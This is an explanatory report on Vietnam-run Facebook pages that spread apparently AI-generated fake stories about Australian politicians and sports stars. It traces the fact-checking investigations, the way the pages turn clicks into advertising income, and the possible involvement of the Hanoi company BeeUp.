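# Vietnam-run Facebook pages and AI-generated disinformation about Australian politics

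## What the April 2026 reporting found, and what followed

Since mid-2025, people in Vietnam have been using Facebook pages to send Australians to ad-filled websites. The sites publish apparently AI-generated articles about things that Australian politicians and athletes never said or did. Most of the public evidence comes from two news agencies, Agence France-Presse (AFP) and the Australian Associated Press (AAP). AFP published an investigation on 15 April 2026 into pages that had started as sports fan pages. AAP's fact-checking desk had been writing about similar pages since October 2025 and was still finding new false stories in mid-November 2026.

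### Pages, administrators and targets

A Facebook page is a public profile for a brand, group or cause, run by one or more administrators. Readers can open a page's transparency data, a short record of the countries its administrators are in, the date it was created and its former names. Reinwald (2026), in *The fake political news pages fooling countless Aussies*, used that record to show that a page trading on the name of the national daily The Australian had twelve administrators in Vietnam and had once been a fan page for the British soap opera Emmerdale. This is a repurposed page, one that gathers followers on one subject before its owners rename it or switch it to another. Nearly every statement that a page is "Vietnam-run" rests on this record, which gives the administrators' countries but not their names or employers.

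Disinformation is false content spread by people who know it is false or do not care, while misinformation is false content spread in good faith. The same made-up quote can be disinformation when a page administrator posts it and misinformation when a reader who believes it shares it. Clickbait is a post written to make people click a link, regardless of the quality of the linked page. Engagement means reactions, comments, shares and clicks, which Facebook uses to decide how widely to show a post.

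The same few people keep appearing in the stories. In October 2026, the AAP reporter Matthew Elmas, in *Foreign disinformation network targets Australians with fake breaking news*, listed five whom a single page, 365 Daily News, repeatedly targeted. Anthony Albanese is the prime minister and leads the Labor Party. Pauline Hanson, a senator from Queensland, leads One Nation, which AFP describes as far-right. Penny Wong is the foreign minister. Fatima Payman, from Western Australia, entered the Senate for Labor in 2022 and now sits as the only representative of her own party, Australia's Voice. Peta Credlin is a television presenter and the only one of the five who holds no office. In a common plot, Hanson or Credlin accuses Albanese, Wong or Payman in parliament or live on air, leaving the room speechless.

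### AFP's investigation

AFP tracked more than a dozen sports and human-interest pages that mixed real news with fabrication. They started in mid-2025, had names like "Swimming Secrets" and "Tennis Triumph", and looked like fan pages. One false claim, reported by Chen, Romero and Heung in *‘Industrial’ clickbait disinformation targets Australian politics*, was that the swimmer Mollie O'Callaghan would skip the next Olympics if a trans athlete could compete there. Several pages with tens of thousands of followers later switched to posting only about Australian national politics. Some posts drew thousands of shares, and the posts linked to websites of AI-generated articles and advertisements.

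One of the most widespread false claims was that Hanson had launched a $12 million lawsuit against Albanese's Labor Party. The version with the AFP reporters' bylines says "$12 million" without specifying the currency. The reprint in a Malaysian newspaper, The Star's *'Industrial' clickbait disinformation targets Australian politics*, says "US$12 million", which is most likely an editor's addition. Another post falsely claimed that Hanson had read out Wong's record "on live TV" on CNN. Commenters cheered Hanson on and wrote that it was time for Wong, who was born in Malaysia, to "go home".

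AFP ran the articles through several AI-detection tools, including one it had helped develop, and reported that they were "likely machine-generated". It gave no scores, so the finding is best treated as probable.

Chen and colleagues had three kinds of clue about who was behind the pages and websites. Identical posts appeared on the swimming pages and the tennis pages. The websites held material in several languages, including titles in Vietnamese. Facebook's transparency data listed several administrators in Vietnam, although the contact details on the pages belonged to American hotels and casinos. AFP does not explain these contact details, which could be a disguise or left over from an earlier use of the pages.

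AFP wrote that it could not independently verify the provenance of the pages or the websites. Its report therefore establishes only the country where the administrators are located, and makes it likely that the pages were connected. Identical text does not prove common ownership, though, since Elmas found Indonesian users copying the text of such posts to earn money from the traffic themselves. AFP named no company and produced no evidence that the Vietnamese state directs the pages. By the time the report came out, Meta had removed 13 of the pages, and a One Nation spokesperson had called them foreign interference.

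In 2025, AFP had found more than 30 similar baseball-themed pages, mostly run from Vietnam, that published false political claims ahead of the World Series in the United States. Its fact-checkers had also debunked similar material about Dutch politicians. In Australia, another page, AU News Today, began publishing political stories in mid-February 2026 that mirrored those on the sports pages.

AFP also mentions AAP's work and describes the network AAP had uncovered as "similar", not as the same one. The pages in that network posed as news outlets, while the pages AFP tracked posed as fans. AAP had also written about swimming pages, such as Swim Hub and Swim Aquatics, that look much closer to AFP's. They carried the O'Callaghan story, moved from swimming to politics, and claimed that Hanson was suing Albanese. Some of them may well be among the pages AFP tracked, but AFP named only two pages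 from its sports network. Neither appears in AAP's fact-checks from those months, and no source has matched AFP's pages to AAP's. The account below is based on pages that AAP examined, unless another source is named.

### Swimming pages turn to politics, October 2025 to January 2026

AAP covered the O'Callaghan story six months before AFP's report. Elmas (2025), in *Fake posts stir up fears of Aust Olympic swimming boycott*, traced a version to the page Swimming Life, which claimed that the 200-metre freestyle champion was refusing to take part in the 2028 Olympics if Lia Thomas, an American transgender swimmer, competed. Posts making the same claim on other pages drew several million more views. Swim Hub added that the Australian Sports Commission supported O'Callaghan and that the whole country might boycott the Games. Swimming Australia, the sport's national body, said O'Callaghan had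 never given an interview about transgender athletes, and the commission denied the claim about its support. The premise that Thomas might compete was also wrong, because swimming's international federation barred Thomas from elite women's events in 2022 and Thomas lost a legal challenge to that decision in 2024.

Nine days later, the pages targeted another Olympic champion, Kyle Chalmers. *Chalmers latest target of fake LGBTQI posts on Facebook* (Elmas, 2025) found that Swim Hub and Swim Aquatics had shared a fake threat, attributed to Chalmers, to leave the Australian team if "tickets are sold to LGBT athletes".

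The political posts began around the start of December, after the Senate suspended Hanson in late November for wearing a burqa in the chamber. Elmas reported in *Fabricated quotes fuel false claims about Hanson, Albanese* (2025) that the administrators of Swim Aquatics, Super Swimming and Swim Hub followed the suspension with false claims that she was taking Albanese to court in the United States because the case "was covered up" at home. In other versions, she was suing over bribes to fellow politicians or backing a suit by Peter Dutton, the former opposition leader. The $12 million lawsuit in AFP's report appears related to these stories, though neither agency makes the connection. The three pages had published more than 30 posts about Australian politicians by then, and their writers did not know the subject well. One post called Sussan Ley, the opposition leader at the time, the deputy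 leader of her own party while also describing a challenge to her leadership.

A post of 8 December opened with two real policies, the national ban on social media for children under 16 and a ban on smartphones in Sydney classrooms. It then added fake quotes in which Albanese urged people to charge their phones less and Hanson replied that he wanted the people to suffer. Elmas (2025), in *No, Hanson has not called for Apple to remove LGBTQI apps*, describes this as the usual method: take actual news and add a development that never occurred, so that a controversy seems to be under way. He also found two more Vietnam-based swimming pages, Swim The World and Swimming Times, doing the same. Swimming Times combined swimming with politics by falsely reporting that O'Callaghan had come out in support of Hanson.

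On 14 December a mass shooting at Bondi Beach in Sydney killed at least 15 people, and the authorities declared it a terrorist attack. Swim Aquatics published four posts about it within 24 hours. One claimed that Hanson had announced, to cheers, that millions of Muslims could lose their Australian citizenship. The linked article dated her speech to the day of the attack but then referred to the Bondi Junction stabbings, a different crime from 2024. *Disinformation operation targets Bondi terrorist attack* (Elmas, 2025) also describes an article on Australian politics, published on a mostly Italian-language website, that still ended with a chatbot's offer to make the story more dramatic or rewrite it in tabloid style. That leftover text is better evidence of machine writing than any detection tool can give.

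In early January the same cluster of pages invented a public row between the treasurer, Jim Chalmers, and his own government over wasted money, as Elmas reported in *Disinformation pages concoct spat between PM, treasurer* (2026). As the Australian Open approached, the pages began combining politics with tennis. Dirga (2026), in *Disinformation pages serve fake quotes from Aussie tennis star*, collected a series of posts about Alex de Minaur, the country's best-known current player. One claimed that de Minaur had lost a match at the United Cup, a team event, because Albanese had rigged it to punish him for supporting Hanson, but de Minaur had won that match. Others claimed that Albanese had called him mediocre, that Hanson had defended him and, in capital letters, that his mother had broken her silence.

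### News outlets, football clubs and condolences, March to August 2026

AAP's investigation of 31 March concerned pages that posed as newspapers called The Australian, Australia Times and The Australian Bulletin. *Vietnam disinformation pages masquerade as Australian news sites* (Reinwald, 2026) describes an invented story in which Hanson demanded that Payman repay $75 million from insider trading. One of the more than 600 comments on the post thanked Hanson for exposing her. Another post claimed that Albanese was in tears as the public called for his resignation, and its AI-generated photograph showed Australian flags with the stars in the wrong places. A third claimed that Hanson had collapsed in parliament, and she had to issue a denial.

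The fake stories continued after AFP's report, with no visible break. Five days later, *Aussies targeted by fake reports of political squabbles* (Summers, 2026) described one about a shouting match between Payman and Angus Taylor, the new opposition leader, that had supposedly left "the entire senate electrified". Taylor sits in the House of Representatives, so he and Payman, a senator, would not meet in debate. The page behind the story, Pet Happiness Club, had administrators in Vietnam and Sierra Leone.

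In late May, *Collingwood AFL stars targeted by foreign disinformation operation* (Banfield, 2026) reported that two Facebook pages, Magpie Drama Hub and Magpie Nation Hub, were posting new falsehoods daily. Both presented themselves as fan pages for Collingwood, a Melbourne club in the Australian Football League, but their administrators were in Vietnam, Bangladesh and Afghanistan. The pages claimed that the player Nick Daicos had spent $2 million on a homeless shelter in Melbourne, using photographs of shelters in Utah and British Columbia. They also showed other players visiting children with brain cancer, in images that carried the hidden watermark of Google's image generator. Similar pages existed for supporters of several other Australian football and rugby league clubs. One page attributed an outburst about biased officials to Collingwood's coach, and nearly identical words had appeared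 under the names of coaches and players in other sports around the world.

By June 2026, AAP had identified dozens of Vietnam-linked pages, according to *Foreign-linked disinformation page targets NZ politics* (Lee, 2026), which reports on one that posed as a New Zealand news outlet. The true number is surely higher. Australia's public broadcaster had examined a selection of pages, and in a forum repost of its findings, *ALBANESE LOSES IT AS BARNABY JOYCE TEARS INTO HIM*, the disinformation researcher Timothy Graham of Queensland University of Technology says they are probably "the tip of the iceberg".

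The pages kept posting about politics as well as sport. In June, the page The Viral Brief claimed that Hanson was suing the public broadcaster, the ABC, over an ambush on its discussion programme Q+A, which the ABC had cancelled the year before. A second post accused Albanese of crimes punishable by 30 years in prison and attributed the accusation to the Liberal MP Andrew Hastie. Elmas noted in *Foreign disinformation pages target Hanson, Hastie* (2026) that the post linked to an article explaining that the claim was fabricated. He does not explain the contradiction. Someone may have asked a chatbot only to write up the story, and it checked the claim as well, but this is a guess.

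The swimming pages came back under new names before the Commonwealth Games, which opened in Glasgow on 23 July. AU Swim Aquatics, which dated from 2 April 2026, claimed that Kyle Chalmers had withdrawn from the team over a "family scandal", while he was posting training videos and counting down the days. Elmas (2026), in *Comm Games swim team targeted with disinformation*, notes that the page resembled Swim Aquatics, which had disappeared. After the Games, one page claimed that the English swimmer Adam Ramsay-Peaty had called Sam Williamson, who had beaten him twice, a cheat, and another claimed that Williamson had threatened to sue. Elmas (2026), in *Disinformation pages target Commonwealth Games heroes*, found no trace of either remark outside the posts.

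Some of the sports posts make hardly any claim. AU Swim Aquatics sent its "deepest condolences" to the retired champion Dawn Fraser without giving a reason, and commenters mourned her, though she was alive and posting on Facebook herself. Elmas (2026), in *Disinformation spammers target Australia swimmers and tennis stars*, gathered more examples in late August. Posts claimed that the family of the swimmer Emma McKeon had "shared an update" on her situation, and that Lleyton Hewitt, the former Wimbledon champion, was going through an "incredibly difficult time". The Hewitt post used a real photograph of him, with tears added using AI. A post about the long-distance swimmer Moesha Johnson broke off in mid-sentence just before the news. Such posts get readers to click the link but give fact-checkers little to refute, because readers infer the death or illness themselves.

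### September to November 2026, and the Victorian election

In September, more than a dozen pages carried a fabricated breakfast-television interview in which Payman, a senator from Western Australia, called the host, Natalie Barr, a racist. Elmas, in *Foreign disinformation pages target Australian senator*, found the same scene on a page named Rylan's Realm, with Barr replaced by Rylan Clark, a British television personality. Another fabricated story that month described Hanson questioning Wong about an $82 million funding scandal at Senate Estimates, the hearings where senators examine government spending. No Estimates hearings took place in September.

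The stories about the Barr interview, the Estimates scandal and an insult from Albanese to Credlin appeared on multiple pages in near-identical wording. Some of these pages had names that suit a news outlet, such as Daily Observer and Pacific Ledger, while others were called Future Cinema, Gaming Video and Mood Space. In late October, four of the Vietnam-run pages published a fake message from Hanson that described a new health problem and asked for prayers. In *Foreign disinformation operators fake Pauline Hanson health scare*, Elmas puts the combined views in the tens of thousands and quotes readers who sent their love.

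One of the false stories that AAP examined involved a Victorian politician and appeared ahead of the state election due in November. On 9 November, Pacific Ledger reported a "civil war" in the Labor Party, claiming that Jacinta Allan, whom it called the premier of Victoria, had turned on Albanese. The linked article said she had called for his removal. In *Disinformation pages invent feud between Anthony Albanese and Jacinta Allan*, Elmas wrote that Allan had said nothing of the kind and had not been premier since late July, when she lost a leadership ballot to Ben Carroll. Little in the story seems made to affect the state vote, because Victorian voters would be among the first to notice the error about Allan's position, and the story was mainly about Albanese, a federal politician who was not standing in the election.

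Pacific Ledger's other stories from those weeks had similar flaws. In one, Albanese had a tense interview with the presenter Michael Rowland, who had left the ABC in February. In another, the veteran MP Bob Katter attacked Payman in parliament over remarks about the Irish Republican Army, although Katter and Payman sit in different chambers. Summers had pointed out the same mistake in April.

The latest Australian case that AAP has described, from 18 November, suggests that some of these stories are adapted from American hoaxes. Daily Observer, whose administrators were in Vietnam and the United States, falsely claimed that Credlin had given the former prime minister Kevin Rudd three days to account for $120 million from a consultancy that profited from his policies, or face the National Anti-Corruption Commission. The post spread widely and reached a discussion group for residents of Bundaberg,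 a town in Queensland. Elmas, in *Disinformation pages target former prime minister with phoney corruption scandal*, matched the story to an earlier American hoax, in which Senator John Kennedy gave Barack Obama three days to return $120 million that he had made from his health-care law, or face the Justice Department. Donald Trump had promoted that version in May, and Kennedy had said that it was fake.

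Six days after the Rudd story, the fact-checking site Lead Stories reported in *Good Morning Vietspam* (2026) that Belgian and Dutch investigators had found more than 750 Facebook pages spreading AI-generated stories, with Belgians among their targets. Lead Stories also reported that these pages resembled the ones aimed at the United States.

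## How an invented story becomes advertising money

A fake story about an Australian politician earns money when a reader leaves Facebook for a website that carries advertisements. Meta also pays some creators directly for posts that perform well, but the pages that AFP and AAP examined kept sending readers to outside websites. People who have studied these pages agree on how the stories make money but disagree about what the operators want.

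### From followers to clicks

The pages first gather followers, often with harmless material. AFP's *Phony AI content stealing fan attention during baseball playoffs* describes the American network of 2025, in which 32 pages with names such as "Dodgers Dynasty" had a combined 248,000 followers. One post showed the baseball star Shohei Ohtani surrounded by puppies and praised him for building a $5 million dog sanctuary. In another, he tipped a struggling waitress hundreds of dollars on a $60 bill. Other posts credited the same tip to Aaron Judge of the New York Yankees and Jarren Duran of the Boston Red Sox. When AFP rang the American phone numbers on the pages, it reached unconnected places such as a motel and a doctor's office. The hotel and casino details on the Australian sports pages were therefore probably similar filler.

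The owner of a page with followers can change its name and subject. All three of the fake newspapers that Reinwald examined had gone through several names, many of them connected with Emmerdale, a soap opera set in Yorkshire, and had only recently turned to Australia. Emmerdale fans are an unlikely audience for Australian politics, so the owners may have wanted an established page more than those particular followers. Lavigne, Desblancs-Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Facebook's News Slop Economy*, traced 340 mostly Vietnam-run pages aimed at Canada, the United States, Britain and Europe, and found that the operators created and renamed them in synchronised batches. Some operators use new pages instead. Duke (2025), in *Beware Of Fake Fan Pages Spreading False Stories About Your Favorite Celebrities*, found that many fake fan pages were only weeks old when they began posting false stories.

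The next step is the story, which on the political pages is usually a quarrel. Elmas examines a typical example, from the page Mood Space, in *Foreign-run page spreads political disinformation*. On 10 September 2026 the page announced a heated television debate between Peta Credlin and the environment minister, Murray Watt, that never took place. The picture placed the two side by side, both with unnatural complexions, and Google's hidden watermark showed that it had been made with Google's AI tools. A comment under the post linked to a website with a longer version of the same false story, surrounded by advertisements.

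The writers reuse their fictional dialogue. In a post of 14 July, the American senator Mark Kelly told Vice-President JD Vance to shut his "dirty mouth". On 19 August, Mood Space gave the line to Pauline Hanson in an invented debate with Anthony Albanese. A day later, another post had the British MP Rupert Lowe shouting it at the mayor of London. Elmas reports all three posts in *Disinformation accounts concoct fake Hanson-Albanese TV debate*. Hanson's invented $50 million lawsuit against the ABC programme Q+A also appeared on more than one page, including The Viral Brief in June and The Aussie Way. AAP FactCheck's *Disinformation pages churn out bogus ABC lawsuits for clicks* notes that similar accounts overseas use the same copy-and-paste format for other public figures. Lavigne and colleagues found operators using one template for politicians from opposing parties.

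The web address displayed under a post may not be the site the link opens. Duke followed one such link from a series of stories about Micky Dolenz, the last surviving member of the 1960s pop group The Monkees. In June and July 2025, a page called Country Roots Revival ran three stories in which Dolenz was rushed to hospital, after a fall, a collapse on stage and an accident in Texas. While Dolenz was supposedly fighting for life in the Texas hospital, Duke was sitting near him in a Californian restaurant and got a selfie with him. In October, a related page, Daydream Beat, posted that Dolenz had been in a motorway crash. The link under that post displayed the address vitalzen.biz but sent the reader to feji.io, which carried the article and the advertisements.

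The Australian, the page named after the national daily, posted an average of 11 times a day in March 2026, and Australia Times and The Australian Bulletin published the same posts at the same time. All three sent readers to soapspoiler.net, a website whose name reflects the pages' earlier focus on soap operas. Each page also listed an email address at FbTarget, a Hanoi-based tool that lets one person schedule posts on many pages at once. The addresses do not show that FbTarget's owners ran the pages, because anyone in the world can use such tools, as the cybercrime investigator Ken Gamble told Reinwald.

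### The case of 365 Daily News

Elmas reports that users in Vietnam manage the Facebook page 365 Daily News, which began posting about Australian politics in August 2026. What the page published before then, if anything, is unknown.

On 9 September the page posted that Canberra had "erupted into political controversy" at a Senate Estimates hearing. The post claimed that Hanson had produced documents about $82 million in spending linked to Penny Wong's department. It mentioned overseas grants, consultancy payments and taxpayer-funded programs but named no grant or consultant, and it hedged with words such as "alleged". The post carried images of both senators, and a comment underneath linked to a longer version on an ad-filled website.

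Elmas disproved the story using Parliament's published schedule of Estimates transcripts, which lists no hearings in September, when Hanson supposedly confronted Wong. A search for any occasion on which Hanson had questioned Wong at Estimates about an $82 million funding controversy also found nothing. Many people who shared the post seem to have believed it, and one added the comment "More Labor corruption!"

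At least seven other pages ran near-identical posts: Australia Diaries, Aussie Vibes, American Political Review, The Daily Brief, Pacific Ledger, Veridox Press and Capital Current Files. On 26 September, 365 Daily News published another invented story, in which Albanese called Credlin an "insult to Australian values". Elmas lists twelve pages that carried it. Only The Daily Brief is on both lists, so the two stories appeared on at least 18 pages besides 365 Daily News. One of these, Australia Times, has the same name as one of the fake newspapers from March. If it is the same page, it was still active six months after AAP exposed it.

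Elmas found that several accounts belonging to the Indonesian users who copy such posts for money had posted the text of the Credlin story in April, five months before 365 Daily News did. The Vietnam-run page was therefore reusing old material, which it may have taken from the Indonesians or from an earlier post that both had seen.

### Why sport comes first and anger follows

Sports fans are a ready audience for invented stories. In June 2026, AAP FactCheck's *Foreign disinformation operation targeting footy fans* reported dozens of fake fan pages for clubs in Australia's two biggest football competitions, the Australian Football League (AFL) and the National Rugby League (NRL). People in Vietnam ran most of them. Anne Kruger, who studies online disinformation at the University of Queensland, told AAP FactCheck that the operators chose the subject deliberately. Supporters identify with a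 club and follow its players through good and bad seasons, and Kruger points out that ordinary losses and injuries already make "grown adults cry". A post about a player therefore reaches many kinds of people who already have a reason to click.

Invented stories make stronger bait when they draw on real misfortunes. Nathan Merritt, a retired rugby league player, revealed a terminal cancer diagnosis in March 2026. Within days, his friends and former teammates saw a fake family statement on Facebook announcing his death, and staff at the Redfern All Blacks, a Sydney club, were exchanging calls and messages. Other stories fit any club, so a writer can reuse them by changing only the team. AAP FactCheck's *Foreign AFL disinformation operation targets Hawthorn Hawks fans* describes near-identical posts on several pages about the death of a devoted female supporter.

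The pages can move easily from sport to politics because many of their sports posts are already partly political. Football pages carried stories that players had refused to wear rainbow armbands, and that the Brisbane player Lachie Neale had testified in court against the "ISIS brides", women returning from former Islamic State territory in Syria. In another story, a winner of the Brownlow Medal, the AFL's award for its best player, argued with Penny Wong on live television. A swimming page that has already posted about transgender athletes can start posting about Hanson and Albanese with little change.

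Anger can bring a post more views and more clicks. Kruger says that Facebook's algorithm is more likely to push highly controversial posts into people's feeds. A quarrel may also make more of the people who see a post click on it. *Inside the Business of Monetizing American Hate From Cambodia* (2026), the Center for the Study of Organized Hate's investigation of 500 similar pages, cites research showing that negative wording increases the share of people who click on news, and evidence that misinformation that provokes outrage is very good at generating engagement. Dali Kaafar, a cybersecurity professor at Macquarie University, told Reinwald much the same about political content.

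This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it on the Vietnam-run pages. A test would compare the clicks on a page's sports posts with those on its political posts, and only the operators and Meta have those figures. The operators' behaviour is mixed evidence. Several of AFP's sports pages gave up sport for politics, which suggests that politics paid better at the time. But swimming pages were back before the Commonwealth Games, and the football pages stayed with football. Even Mood Space, which posts mostly about political rows, invented a story about Hanson donating almost $500,000 to farmers, veterans and rural hospitals. The journalist Craig Silverman, who investigates digital deception, told AFP that operators like these will use whatever works. They appear to follow the news and the sporting calendar, and to use anger as one of several reliable options.

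### Who supplies the advertisements

Neither AFP nor AAP names the advertising companies on the websites aimed at Australians. The closest evidence comes from the Canadian study, because most of the pages it covers are also run from Vietnam and lead to websites of made-up news. Lavigne and colleagues found that those websites earned money through Google's advertising systems and other automated exchanges. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate reports that operators in Cambodia used Google AdSense, a service through which website owners sell advertising space, on 39 websites posing as American news outlets. Google is therefore the most likely source of advertisements on the sites aimed at Australians, but no published report confirms this.

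Advertisers who buy space through automated systems usually choose an audience, and software places their advertisements on pages those people are reading. The advertisers may never learn which websites carried them. *Vietnamese firm targets Canadians with fake AI news for profit* (Szeto, Yates and colleagues, 2026), an investigation for Canada's public broadcaster, linked a network of pages and websites to a Vietnamese company. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, quotes the investigation's list of advertisements that appeared beside the fake articles, including some for fungus medication, the Bank of Montreal and tourism in Nova Scotia. Money spent on these advertisements therefore helped pay for false news about Canada.

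Advertisers use tools meant to keep their ads off junk websites, with mixed results. Adweek's *AI Slop Is Fooling Advertisers' Verification Tools* (July 2026) covered a report by two advertising-industry bodies and a data company on "slop", cheap AI content that exists mainly to collect advertising money. Slop was passing the quality checks, and some advertisers were paying more to appear next to it than they would have paid on legitimate publishers' sites.

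Sport may also help these pages earn advertising money. AdExchanger's *AI Slop Spoofs Popular Sports Sites* describes more than 200 websites that mixed AI-generated sports articles with stolen ones, some under names such as "BBC Sportss". Two advertising companies, Criteo and Sharethrough, had supplied banner ads to many of them. DoubleVerify, the measurement firm that found the sites, thinks their owners chose sport because advertisers consider it safer than hard news. No one has tied these sites to the Vietnam-run pages. But if advertisers have the same preference on those pages, a page that switches from swimming to politics would earn less per reader, and its political posts would have to attract enough extra clicks to make up the difference.

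### What one post is worth

Website owners commonly measure advertising income as revenue per thousand views (RPM), which is what they earn for every thousand page views. The income from one Facebook post is then:

earnings = post views × share who click × pages read per visit × RPM ÷ 1,000

Suppose that a post gets 100,000 views, 2% of the viewers click, and each visitor opens 1.5 pages. The website receives 3,000 page views and, at an RPM of US$10, earns US$30. The click rate, pages per visit and RPM are round numbers for illustration. No published investigation gives any of these figures for any of these websites.

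The average monthly wage in Vietnam was about 6.7 million dong in 2023, or roughly US$275. Wages are higher in Hanoi, so $500 a month is a reasonable guess for one office worker there. At $30 per 100,000 post views, a page would need about 1.7 million views a month to earn that much. This number varies greatly with the two least certain inputs, as the table shows for visitors who open 1.5 pages each.

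| Share of viewers who click | Views needed at an RPM of $2 | Views needed at an RPM of $5 | Views needed at an RPM of $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 million | 6.7 million | 3.3 million |
| 2% | 8.3 million | 3.3 million | 1.7 million |
| 5% | 3.3 million | 1.3 million | 0.7 million |

The page called The Australian published 11 posts a day, or about 330 a month, so each post would need some 5,000 views to pay one $500 monthly salary on the original assumptions. That is believable, since Reinwald found that thousands of people saw some of the posts. But the page had twelve administrators, and paying each of them $500 would take 20 million views a month, or about 60,000 per post. The three fake newspapers had only 36,000 followers in total. The twelve almost certainly ran other pages as well, or did this for only part of their working day.

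Most pages post less often. Lead Stories reports almost a million posts in two years from the 750 pages in the Belgian and Dutch investigation, or just under two per page per day. The 340 pages in the Canadian study posted at a similar rate, publishing 355,296 posts from 2025 onwards, although 3,919 of those appeared on the busiest day, 4 May 2026. A page that posts twice a day would need about 28,000 views per post to support one person in Hanoi, and few pages can count on that when the median following is 11,000. If the same person ran ten such pages from the same stock of stories, each post would need only about 2,800 views.

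The Canadian study also allows a rough estimate for a whole network. Lavigne and colleagues counted more than 95 million reactions, comments and shares, or about 270 per post. The number of clicks on the links could be several times higher or lower. If it were the same, and each visitor again opened 1.5 pages, the websites would have earned about $285,000 at an RPM of $2 and about $1.4 million at an RPM of $10. Before costs, that would cover between 30 and 160 Hanoi salaries over a year and a half.

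The little that others have said about the money is consistent with that estimate. In *Conspiracy Clickbait* (2022), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue judged that three earlier Vietnam-based networks aimed at Americans were earning substantial sums relative to average Vietnamese incomes. Duke adds that individual stories may never go viral, but the income comes from having thousands of them.

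## The view that the pages are a business without a political aim

Dali Kaafar, a cybersecurity professor at Macquarie University, sees an "industrialised content" model behind pages like these, in which businesses known as content farms mass-produce cheap imitation news for advertising money. Kaafar told Reinwald that the motive is mainly commercial "in many cases". If that is true of the Australian pages, they feature Anthony Albanese and Pauline Hanson, as they do Olympic swimmers, because Australians click on stories about them.

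This view is about what the operators want, so it can be true even if the pages do harm. Kaafar thinks that a content farm with a large audience can spread misleading and polarising stories without meaning to, especially when politics is in the news. Settling the question therefore takes evidence about the operators rather than the readers. If a page kept to a political line even though it lost clicks by doing so, a business motive would not explain it. If a party or a government paid for the posts, the client would have a political aim even if the operator had none.

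### The three fake newspapers

The best evidence about who runs any of the Australian pages comes from AAP's March 2026 investigation of three of them, The Australian, Australia Times and The Australian Bulletin.

The pages' stories appeared to take sides. In one, Barnaby Joyce, a One Nation MP, tabled a bill targeting Penny Wong that would keep overseas-born Australians and dual citizens out of positions in parliament. In another, the opposition leader, Angus Taylor, accused Labor of spending up to $150 million to buy votes in the South Australian election. Reinwald found no record of the bill or the accusation.

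Other stories didn't help any political cause. Several posts were about Hanson's health, in addition to the one about her collapse. A campaign for Hanson would gain little by telling her supporters that she was ill, but a page that depends on clicks for income would gain a good deal. Someone who only wanted to spread confusion might also have written these posts.

Facebook supplies the administrators' countries, so these are harder to fake than anything the administrators type in. Administrators could perhaps disguise their location with software, but people posing as an Australian newspaper would have every reason to appear to be in Australia. All twelve administrators of The Australian were in Vietnam. Twelve is a lot for one fan page, which suggests an office where colleagues share accounts. The Australian Bulletin had administrators in Vietnam and Indonesia. The details for Australia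 Times were unclear, so that page's connection with Vietnam rests on what it shared with the other two.

The pages used to be Emmerdale fan pages. That alone would be weak evidence, because a page can change hands, but soapspoiler.net, the website that all three linked to, kept its soap-opera name. The people who now invent stories about Australian politics therefore probably also ran the soap pages, or took over the whole business from those who did. Gossip of this kind is common in this trade, and Lead Stories lists it among the milder contents of the Dutch and Belgian pages.

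The shared website is the best sign of a common business. Whoever owns soapspoiler.net receives the advertising income from all three pages, and few people would send readers to a stranger's site for nothing. The business could still involve several parties, for example if the site's owner pays other people to bring in readers.

The FbTarget email addresses are harder to interpret. The contact page of soapspoiler.net also named FbTarget, and a customer would not obviously need an address at the tool's own domain, so there is slight evidence of a connection beyond using the software. But page owners can enter any contact details they like, and the sports pages AFP examined listed those of American hotels.

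That contact page also named a second Vietnamese company, Bee Up, which most other journalists write as BeeUp. It manages fan pages and says it offers "knowledge and solutions" drawn from "accumulated secrets" to people who want to make money online. The listing is probably genuine, because a Hanoi company would be an odd cover to invent for an Australian newspaper. But Bee Up teaches others how to make money, so one of its students could have built the site from its materials and left the company's name in place. Neither Bee Up nor FbTarget answered AAP's questions.

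Ken Gamble, who pointed out that anyone can use such tools, agreed with Kaafar that the pages probably follow an advertising model aimed at maximum profit. But he thought it "premature to rule out other actors or sinister motivations" without a deeper technical investigation. One of the pages, The Australian, claimed authorisation from the Australian Christian Lobby, in imitation of the statements on political advertisements. The lobby told AAP that it knew nothing about the page. The false claim fits Gamble's caution, since either a business or a political operation might add such a line to look trustworthy.

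### What BeeUp's chief executive said

Ngo Dang Hung, the chief executive of BeeUp, had not answered any of the reporters in the Netherlands, Belgium, Sweden and Australia who wrote about his company. In November 2026 he spoke on camera for the first time, after Pointer, an investigative team at the Dutch public broadcaster KRO-NCRV, reached him through the Vietnamese journalist Vo Kieu "Bao" Uyen.

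The interview was part of a joint investigation with the Flemish public broadcaster VRT, Leiden University's fact-checking site Nieuwscheckers, and Lead Stories. *Vietnamese nepnieuwsfabrieken verklaren 70 BN’ers onterecht dood op Facebook*, by Vermanen, Druijf and colleagues, describes 756 Dutch-language pages whose Vietnamese managers kept their role secret. In two years the pages published at least 931,000 posts, most of them AI-generated or translated items about celebrities, television programmes and politics. They also falsely announced the deaths of at least 70 well-known Dutch people and 20 Flemish ones, including King Willem-Alexander, the football coach Louis van Gaal and the retired cyclist Eddy Merckx. The team attributes at least half of both the pages and the false death reports to BeeUp.

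The Dutch-language pages used the same method that AAP found in Australia, posting links in the comments to dozens of Vietnamese-run news sites. They had 8.7 million followers in total, but a sample showed that many were fake. Fake followers bring in no advertising money, but they make a page look established to the real people who come across it.

Hung told the team that about 25 people work for BeeUp in Hanoi. Each writes posts for three or four countries, mostly in Europe, because Hung finds those countries "fairly easy to exploit" and others bring in too little. He acknowledged that his employees publish fake news and said that "nobody checks the posts."

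Some of this is convenient for him, because a man whose company floods foreign countries with false stories has an interest in appearing careless rather than political. But the size of the operation makes the carelessness believable. If BeeUp's half of the pages posted as often as the rest, the company published about 640 posts a day in Dutch alone. That would be about 25 a day for each employee if all of them worked on the Dutch pages, and each also has two or three other countries to supply. People with that workload cannot check stories. They could still follow a simple order, such as to make one party look good, so the workload is better evidence that the company doesn't care about truth than that it has no political aim.

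Hung's reason for choosing countries is more useful. He described them in commercial terms, by how easy they are to exploit and how much they earn. He was speaking to journalists from two of those countries, and he would not have chosen the word "exploit" to win them over.

Vermanen and colleagues count AAP's March article among the earlier reports about BeeUp. If they are right, BeeUp ran the three fake newspapers, or at least the website that earned money from them. In AAP's own reporting, the evidence for this is the contact page of soapspoiler.net. The similar methods are weak further evidence, because other operators use them too and up to half of the Dutch-language pages may belong to someone else. BeeUp was therefore probably involved in the three newspapers, but this has not been proven. Nothing published so far connects it with the sports pages that AFP tracked.

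### The same trade in other countries

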